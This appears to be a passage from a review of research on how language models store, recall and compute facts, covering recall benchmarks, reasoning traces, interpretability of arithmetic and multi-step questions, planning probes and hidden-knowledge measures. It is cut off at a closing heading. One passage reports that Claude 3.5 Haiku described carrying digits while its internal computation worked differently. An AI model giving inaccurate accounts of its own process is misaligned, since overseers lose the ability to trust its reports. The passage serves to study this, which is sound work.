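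Two other changes improved recall without rewriting the biographies. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of saving them for later, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with one biography each. When they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, accuracy for the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Apparently a model that learns to attach facts to some people's names can then do so for others. Recall stayed poor when a collection of Wikipedia articles and books replaced the celebrity biographies.

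These findings may not fully carry over to real models, which are vastly larger and train on internet text that describes well-known people in many ways. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses similar biographies, argues that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large ones do. The celebrity result suggests that real models could recall many facts they have seen in only one wording. The experiment therefore proves that a model can encode a fact and be unable to recall it, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in practice.

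### WikiProfile: 2,150 facts in 13 models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a model fails to recall a fact it has stored. In their title, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the empty shelves are facts that a model never stored, and the lost keys are facts that it stored but can't get at. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

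Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. One gives the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and asks the model to continue. The other gives the same text and then asks for the bassist's name. Four more test recall without the Wikipedia text. Two are direct and ask who the bassist was, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. The other two are reversed and ask which band Paterson formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

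Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. The score for a question is

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

which leaves out answers that were only partly right or impossible to grade. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as *encoded* if g is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and as *known* if g is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. They test knowledge with and without reasoning, which they call thinking, but always test encoding without it, since a model might otherwise work out an answer that it hadn't stored. This gives five profiles:

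- *Encoding failure*: the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- *Recall failure*: the fact is encoded, but the model doesn't know it even with reasoning.
- *Recall with thinking*: the fact is encoded, and the model knows it only with reasoning.
- *Direct recall*: the fact is encoded, and the model knows it without reasoning.
- *Inference without encoding*: the fact is not encoded, but the model gets it right with reasoning.

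The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller Google models with public weights.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
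| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues' main finding is that the strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encode 95–98% of the facts but can't recall 26–34% of them without reasoning, or 11–12% with it. GPT-5.2, which came out after GPT-5, is an exception. It encodes only 92.1% of the facts and has more recall failures. Even so, recall failures account for over 70% of the facts it gets wrong with reasoning.

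The researchers also conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. However, their results for the Gemma 3 family suggest that recall improves with size as well. Among the facts that each model encoded, the share it recalled directly rises from about 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B model and 47% in the 27B model. This comparison is imperfect because the models encoded different sets of facts. Recall failures also rise, from 13.0% of all facts in the smallest model to 31.6% in the largest, but a model that has encoded few facts has few that it can fail to recall.

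### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are more common for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers usually explained errors on rare facts as facts the models had never learned. That still seems right for small models, whose encoding rates differ far more between rare and popular facts.

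Reversed questions are also harder, an effect Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer "A" when asked what B is. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%. Most of the other models showed a similar difference.

With multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer.

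The model could also answer a multiple-choice question about Paterson's band without a link from Paterson to the band. The options include "Love and Money", so the model could go from the band to its bassist, the direction in which Wikipedia presents the fact, and find that the name matches the question. Or it might rule out the other options. The result shows that the fact wasn't missing altogether, but not that the model stored it in both directions.

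### How much of the gap comes from the test?

"Encoded" requires success on either of two questions, while "known" requires success on all four. Calderon and colleagues chose this on purpose, because one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas robust knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording. But the choice creates a gap all by itself. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, whatever its type, and that the questions were independent. Then

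encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 0.99

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

This imaginary model would encode 99% of facts and know 66%, close to the real results, even though recall questions are no harder for it than encoding questions. The difference between rare and popular facts could have the same explanation. If the chance of passing were 95% for popular facts and 85% for rare ones, the two groups would differ by 2 points on encoding and 29 on knowledge.

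Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, because a model that passes one is more likely to pass the next. This makes the artificial part of the gap smaller, but the published results don't show by how much. The direct questions are a fairer comparison, since they ask for the same answer as the encoding questions. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 35% when it had to pass the reversed questions too. So about half of the 35% depends on counting reversed questions as part of knowing a fact. The 17% is still based on requiring the model to pass both direct questions but only one of the encoding questions. Comparing single questions, with and without the Wikipedia text, would avoid this problem.

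Other choices matter less. The strongest models still encoded nearly all facts when the pass mark was raised from 0.5 to 0.99. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of sampled answers. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between Wikipedia-like and everyday wording, which is surprising given how sensitive models can be to wording elsewhere.

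A more basic limit is that the researchers judge encoding from behaviour. They had little choice, because the weights of the strongest models aren't public. But the Wikipedia text before the answer is over 100 words long on average and may contain enough hints for a good guess. The researchers tried to choose answers that nobody could guess, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so guessing can't be easy. But a stronger model would guess better, and some of its "encoded" facts may be inferences. The researchers could also miss a fact that a model has stored, if neither encoding question brings it out.

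The figure of 95–98% is also for well-documented facts. They come from the first paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which are probably in every large model's training data, and the researchers discarded any fact for which a web search suggested more than one answer. Even the "rare" facts, which come from less visited Wikipedia pages, are far better documented than the opening hours of a village library.

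The size of the recall gap is therefore uncertain, but reasoning provides separate evidence that the gap exists. Reasoning adds nothing to the parameters, and the models had no access to a search engine. In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5–20% of those that weren't encoded. Such a large difference would be hard to explain if the facts had only appeared to be encoded because of lucky guesses.

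### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

Reasoning helps with a sum that takes five steps, but it's less clear why it should help a model recall where Oasis played their first show, which takes no working out. Reasoning might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues looked at how many of the eight answers to each question were correct. When they prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time, as this explanation predicts. Models that their developers had trained to reason improved on both measures, so variety can't be the whole explanation for them.

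Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied models in which users can switch reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this rate throughout and nearly doubled it in one case. Multi-step questions didn't benefit more than one-step questions, although there were few multi-step questions. They then ran more detailed experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and found two mechanisms by which reasoning helps.

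The simpler way reasoning helps recall is by adding computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with this meaningless trace on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. To test whether the gain came only from switching reasoning on, the researchers also tried a trace with a single "Let me think." This helped less, so the length of the text mattered even though it had no content. Each added token gives later tokens more hidden states to draw on, so the model can do more computation before it answers.

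The benefit on SimpleQA-Verified grew until the trace was about 2,000 tokens long, then shrank. Over many samples, the meaningless text never did as well as ordinary reasoning. For single answers, it came fairly close to the averages for ordinary reasoning reported elsewhere in the paper, which are 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those averages cover the same questions, repeating "Let me think." produced most of reasoning's improvement in single-answer accuracy.

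The other mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. To test whether such facts help, the researchers extracted them from the model's reasoning and removed every statement that gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and added the remaining facts to the question. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it named the tenth king when the prompt listed the first nine.

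This fits the earlier findings about training. A bare question may be too different from the text in which the model learned the fact, while a list of related facts resembles that text more closely. The model may be writing its own version of the context that WikiProfile's encoding questions supply. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test this idea directly, but it would explain why reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. On WikiProfile, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

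A model can also prime itself with false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash again, this time with web search, to check the facts in each of its traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, against 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more inventions and more wrong answers. The difference was smaller but remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. Even that doesn't prove that the inventions caused the wrong answers, because something else in a trace could have caused both. Inserting a false fact into a trace with only correct facts would be a better test.

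The practical gain is modest so far. Choosing only traces that state facts and make no factual errors would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Selecting these traces also requires a checker with web access, which could often look up the answer directly.

### Training a model to recall better

Developers teach models to reason mostly by training them on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) suspected that this leaves recall underdeveloped. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved the factual answers of four models that already reasoned by default, but lowered the mathematics scores of three of them. Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with reinforcement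 learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded correct final answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and gave a small penalty for the wrong format.

On new TriviaQA questions, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces raised it to only 63.8%. Some of the improvement carried over to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

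The traces became slightly longer but not visibly better reasoned. Often the trained model stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt point out that the text that best helps a model recall a fact needn't look like an argument to a human reader.

The tiny gain on SimpleQA has two possible explanations. A model with 20 billion parameters may never have stored most of those obscure facts, in which case better recall couldn't help. Or it may have stored them but not learned how to recall them by practicing on trivia. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Running WikiProfile's encoding questions on the SimpleQA facts before and after the training would help, because improvement in recall can only be measured on facts the model had already encoded.

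## What does a model compute before it writes a word?

Many questions have answers that no training text states, so a model can't recall them. If it answers immediately, without a reasoning trace, it has to work out the answer in its hidden states during one run through the layers. Researchers have followed such computations in addition, in questions that combine two facts, and in word problems, where a model has to decide which steps to take before it writes the first one.

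### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, adds two-digit numbers. Anthropic has not published Haiku's number of parameters.

Most single neurons have no one clear meaning, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that imitates their output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 9". For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final logits, then discarded the weak links. They call the result an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing the corresponding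 features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph showed two paths running side by side:

- *Rough size*: a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- *Last digit*: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

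Both paths support 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. This method has no step for carrying a 1, because the rough estimate supplies the tens. The estimate can be off by a few without changing the answer. But if it had been around 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so we would expect this kind of mechanism to be wrong by exactly ten sometimes.

The model gets from "6 and 9" to "5" by looking up the answer in a memorised addition table. This is another case where the same weights store a fact and compute with it.

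The researchers then asked the model for the sum. After it answered 95, they asked how it got there, and it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through separate adjustments of its weights. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence about the method, which matters for reasoning traces too.

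Some of the causal evidence comes from a text that doesn't explicitly ask for addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. The feature for 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model takes the last digit from the table. The model thus uses the same lookup in quite different contexts.

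This account covers a few examples in detail and doesn't show what share of Haiku's additions work this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it reveals only a small part of what the model does.

### Heuristics or rotations?

Two studies of smaller, open-weight models describe addition in different terms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They found a small set of neurons that together explained most of the model's accuracy. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and raises the logits of answers that fit the pattern. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and see no single algorithm behind it.

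Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked instead at how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers. They found a helix, a shape that combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with circles around which the numbers go at regular periods, such as every 10 or every 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 56 share one position. Patching experiments showed that the helix strongly influences the models' answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, which requires only products and sums:

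cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

Each step on the circle with period 10 is 36 degrees. So the number 36 is at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, and 59 is at 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

These accounts mostly don't conflict, because one describes how a model represents numbers and the other describes what its neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic, and it could get the last digit from the circle with period 10. Haiku's two paths also fit both descriptions, since rough size corresponds to a position along the line and the last digit to one on a circle.

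Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together approximate one general rule or have learned many cases separately. The model's errors might help to decide. If it learned the cases separately, like entries in a table, a single entry can be wrong, so that the model fails on 6 and 9 wherever they occur but does well on 6 and 8. A general rule that rotates imprecisely should instead cause confusion between neighbouring digits across all cases.

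### Sums with several steps

To calculate (4 + 5) × 3, a model needs an intermediate result, 9, that it must not print. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 in Haiku raised the logit of "9" and also passed the 9 on to the multiplication if other features indicated that more steps remained.

Anthropic's researchers followed a longer calculation in Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer and more capable model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a variant of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. To allow for differences in how layers represent information, it estimates how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ alters the last layer's hidden states, at the same position and at all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

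J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, norm is the usual normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. A high score for a token means the state tends, on average, to make the model output that token now or later.

Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 when given the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the final position, 21 ranked first in the lens roughly 70% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching confirmed that these depths matter for the answer. The model therefore carried out the steps one after another across its layers.

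Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, tried to repeat it on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda writes that the core claims held up but the arithmetic result did not. Nanda suspects the cause is either a mistake in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities.

### Combining two facts in one run

To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model can first find the performer, John Lennon, and then Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge because he links the prompt to the answer without appearing in either. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

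They built 82,020 such questions from the database Wikidata. A model can get the right answer through a shortcut, so for each model they discarded questions that it answered correctly with a part missing, such as "The spouse of *Imagine* is". They formed two groups of questions for each model, with 172 to 656 questions in each. In one group, the model answered the whole question correctly and also named the performer correctly. In the other, it answered each half correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain those failures.

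Biran and colleagues read the hidden states with a method called Patchscopes. They copied a hidden state into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends in a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder, and the model then names and describes whatever the state contains. The researchers took the state at the last token of "Imagine", tried inserting it at each layer of the second prompt, and sampled three continuations each time. The test is generous, because they counted the bridge as found if any continuation named it.

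The table shows how often they found the bridge and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model | Layers | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | First layer, right answers | First layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
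| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

When the models answered correctly, the bridge appeared on average within roughly the first third of the layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the question. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers find the bridge, attention carries it to the end of the question, and later layers use it to find the answer. But they found no bridge for a quarter to a half of the correct answers. Patchscopes may have missed it, or the models may have found the answer another way.

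This order may explain the failures. Suppose that only layers 8 to 12 of a model hold the link from Lennon to Ono. If information about Lennon reaches the end of the question at layer 7, the model can look up Ono, but if it arrives at layer 14, those layers have already run and the model can't go back to them within the same run.

The averages in the table only partly support this explanation. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later when the answer was wrong, though by just 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. Patchscopes also produced the correct final answer for 33–65% of the questions that the models got wrong. Some of those answers may have formed only after the transfer, because a state inserted into an early layer passes through many layers again.

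A more direct test based on the same idea, called back-patching, copies a hidden state from a later layer to the same position in an earlier layer and lets the run continue. This allows a bridge that formed too late to pass through the layers that hold the next fact. The transfer adds no new information to the model. For up to 66% of the questions the model had failed, at least one such transfer produced the right answer.

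Back-patching is an intervention, so it shows that many of these errors can be corrected. But 66% is the best result, and it counts a question as repaired if any choice of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and picking the right pair requires knowing the answer. The figure therefore measures how many errors at least one transfer could repair, which is more than a user could repair with one fixed transfer. The extra layers of processing might also help for reasons other than the timing of the bridge.

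### Two-step questions in larger models

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce *Austin*. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered *Sacramento*. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a handful of prompts.

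Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 two-step questions on three newer models. They read the bridge with the Jacobian lens and exchanged it for another of the same kind. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they exchanged *spider* for *ant*, and the top answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens gives each token a direction in the hidden states. If the columns of V are the directions for *spider* and *ant*, the exchange is

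c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of *spider* and *ant* in the hidden state h, and c_swapped holds the same two amounts in reverse order. The rest of the hidden state stays as it was. The exchange put the expected new answer first for 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and for 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The remaining questions may have involved a shortcut, or the lens may have captured the bridge too imprecisely.

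Nanda considered another explanation for the successes. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for "French" with a direction for "capital city" and arrive at Paris without looking up the capital of France. Exchanging France for another country would still change the answer, because the directions for France and Paris have something in common. But in that case, exchanging *Paris* directly should work at least as well in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the bridge, such as France, took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer, which supports a sequence of two steps. In Qwen 3.6 27B, exchanging the answer always worked better, so the evidence for two separate steps in that model is weak. Nanda thinks the questions that Qwen could answer were too easy, with too many closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

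Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position of Sonnet 4.5, across a range of layers, except the directions for tokens that the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and grammar judgements hardly fell. On mathematical word problems, it fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. This fits the limit that Biran and colleagues describe, because once the model has written down a result, the next run can use it from the first layer on.

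### Predicting which combinations will fail

A model that knows two facts may fail to combine them because of timing, but *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the representations of the two facts can also interfere with each other. A model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. For example, if two features are both active with strength 1 and the cosine of the angle between their directions is 0.3, reading the hidden state along either direction gives 1.3 instead of 1, because the reading includes 0.3 from the other feature.

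The researchers tried to predict failures without running the combined question at all. For "birth year of the author of *1984*", they ran the model on "author of *1984*" and on "birth year of George Orwell", and saved the hidden state at the last token of each. Their measure of interference for two such vectors a and b is

CI = ½ · |cos(a, b)|

It is 0 for vectors at right angles and at most 0.5. Before calculating it, they subtracted the average hidden state for each type of question from the hidden states of that type, because the type would otherwise dominate the angle.

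They tested Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 26 sets of two-step questions, again using only questions where the model knew both parts. Most of the questions were factual, but some involved steps such as adding 8 to a number and saying whether the result is even. The Llama model failed on 78.4% of the questions, a high rate even for a model with only 3 billion parameters.

To grade the predictions, the researchers ranked the questions by interference and used PR-AUC to measure how well the ranking put failures first. An uninformative ranking gets a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate, here 0.784, instead of the 0.5 it would get on the AUC explained earlier. The interference ranking got 0.873. Results for the other two models were similar.

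The prediction is much better for groups of questions than for single ones. Across bins of questions, average accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of about −0.9, so the method could help developers choose which kinds of question to test. For individual questions the correlation was −0.21, which means interference accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the model succeeded.

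It also depends on subtracting the averages. Without that step, the PR-AUC fell to 0.778, slightly worse than an uninformative ranking, and the correlation changed sign. Lu and colleagues identified the types of question by looking at plots of the hidden states, so the grouping may partly reflect their judgement. Within each type, however, higher interference went with more failures even without the subtraction.

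To check whether the angles only reflect how often the model saw certain words together in training, the researchers trained toy models on artificial commands such as "jump twice", where they knew all the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with success than word frequency or co-occurrence did. They also took 75 toy models that differed only in their random starting point and, for each model, ranked all 75 sets of angles from worst to best at predicting its failures. A model's own angles ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance, which is a statistically significant but small advantage. The angles probably predict mostly which combinations are hard for any model trained on the same data.

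Lu and colleagues found that interference predicts failure, but they didn't change the angle between two representations to see whether the model then succeeded, so interference is only a plausible cause. It is also compatible with the late-bridge explanation, since a model might need more layers to separate two facts that interfere. Applying back-patching to questions with high and low interference would show whether the two explanations account for the same failures.

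### Planning a solution before writing it

A two-step question requires a model to find one hidden result, and a longer word problem also requires it to choose which results to calculate. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this choice with Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 (2024). As in the earlier work on invented biographies, they trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. Most experiments used a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with roughly 100 million parameters.

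A program generated the problems. Each one states how various quantities depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different classrooms, and asks for one of them. The sentences come in random order. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap around after 22, which keeps them small. The solutions in the training data calculate only what the question requires. For example, if a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and asks for Y, the solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E.

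The easier training set had solutions of up to 15 operations. The model solved over 99% of new problems of that length and about 78% of problems with 23 operations, which were longer than any it had seen. It almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity. Since it wrote no plan, it must have worked out in its hidden states which quantities were necessary.

The researchers looked for this plan with a nearly linear probe. They cut the text off before the first step of the solution, added the name of one quantity, and trained the probe to predict whether the answer depends on that quantity. The probe was right for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations and 94.7% in problems with 23. The same probe did much worse on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from training. Another probe could predict which quantities depended on which others even before the model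 had read the question, although the training solutions never required that.

When the researchers replaced the question at the end of a problem with a different one, the model sometimes calculated a quantity it didn't need and still got the right answer. In 51–83% of these cases, depending on the type of problem, the probe had already marked the quantity as necessary before the model wrote the first word of its solution. Across all quantities in such problems, the probe was wrong at most about 10% of the time. Many unnecessary steps therefore begin as errors in planning rather than from random sampling during decoding.

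For wrong answers, the researchers found the first faulty step, which was often an attempt to calculate a quantity before the values it depended on were known, and probed the model just before that step. In 41–59% of cases, the probe wrongly indicated that the quantity was both necessary and ready to calculate. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the errors mainly come from such mistakes in the model's internal states. But in about half the cases, the probe was correct and the model took the faulty step anyway. The readings also come from partway through the solution, so they don't show that the model was bound to fail before it wrote anything.

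The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't change a plan to see whether the solution changed with it. Their experiments with different model shapes are more direct. A model with 20 narrow layers averaged 94.0% across all the tests, while a model with 4 wide layers and about twice as many parameters averaged 68.6%. Within the 20-layer model, early layers identified the quantities closest to the question, and only deeper layers identified those several steps away. Planning seems to take up layers much as a chain of facts does. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model would need less depth if the training solutions spelled out the plan as text.

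It is less certain how far this applies to large models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made outwardly similar mistakes on these problems, calculating unnecessary quantities or using ones they hadn't calculated yet, but their hidden states aren't public.

There is causal evidence that a larger model plans ahead in poetry. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, usually adapting the rest of the line to fit. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed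 them or because the model doesn't always plan. Gurnee and colleagues changed a planned rhyme in a newer Claude model from "fight" to "light", and the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme. Nanda could not reproduce the poetry result in Qwen 3.6 27B.

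## Do internal states contain answers that the output lacks?

Hidden states can contain intermediate results and plans that a model never outputs. Some researchers claim they can also contain the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. This claim goes back mainly to two works from 2023. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues searched for a direction that separates true from false without labels. They relied on logical consistency, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.

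In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues looked in models' internal states for signs that the models' answers were wrong. They found most of the information about correctness at the tokens of the answer, such as "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney". They also reported that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while generating a wrong one. Their probes transferred between similar tasks but not between very different ones, so they concluded that models have several separate signals of truthfulness.

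Detecting an error is easier than knowing the answer. A hidden state may reveal that a model is unsure about Australia's capital without containing "Canberra". Comparing accuracies also doesn't show whether hidden states contain answers that the output lacks. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a typical finding, in which a model is 70% accurate and a probe of its hidden states is 75% accurate. The difference doesn't show that the model knows the truth about an extra 5% of questions and outputs something false, because the probe might be right on 15% of all questions where the model is wrong, and wrong on another 10% where the model is right.

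### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a definition that researchers can test. (Gekhman's work on reasoning and recall came a year later.) They collect many plausible answers to one question, give each a score, and form every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer. The model's knowledge according to that score is

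K = pairs in which the right answer has the higher score / all pairs

A tie counts as a failure. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose the question is which city the Colosseum is in, and there are two right answers and three wrong ones. The scores are invented.

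| Answer | Correct? | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The city of Rome | Yes | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Milan | No | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Florence | No | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Naples | No | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The internal score ranks five of the six pairs correctly (all but "The city of Rome" against "Milan"), so the internal K is 5/6, or 0.83. The external K is 3/6, or 0.5, because "The city of Rome" ranks below all three wrong answers. The difference is 0.33, and the relative gap, the measure Gekhman and colleagues report, is 0.33/0.5, or 67%. Yet this model would usually print "Rome". A model can therefore have a low external K even when its output is usually right, and a relative gap of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of facts are hidden.

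K resembles AUC, but the researchers calculate it separately for each question. Most work on error detection pools the answers to many questions. A score can then get a high AUC by separating easy questions from hard ones, since more of the answers to easy questions are right. A score that only did this would be useless for K, because it would give every answer to the same question the same value.

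### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts

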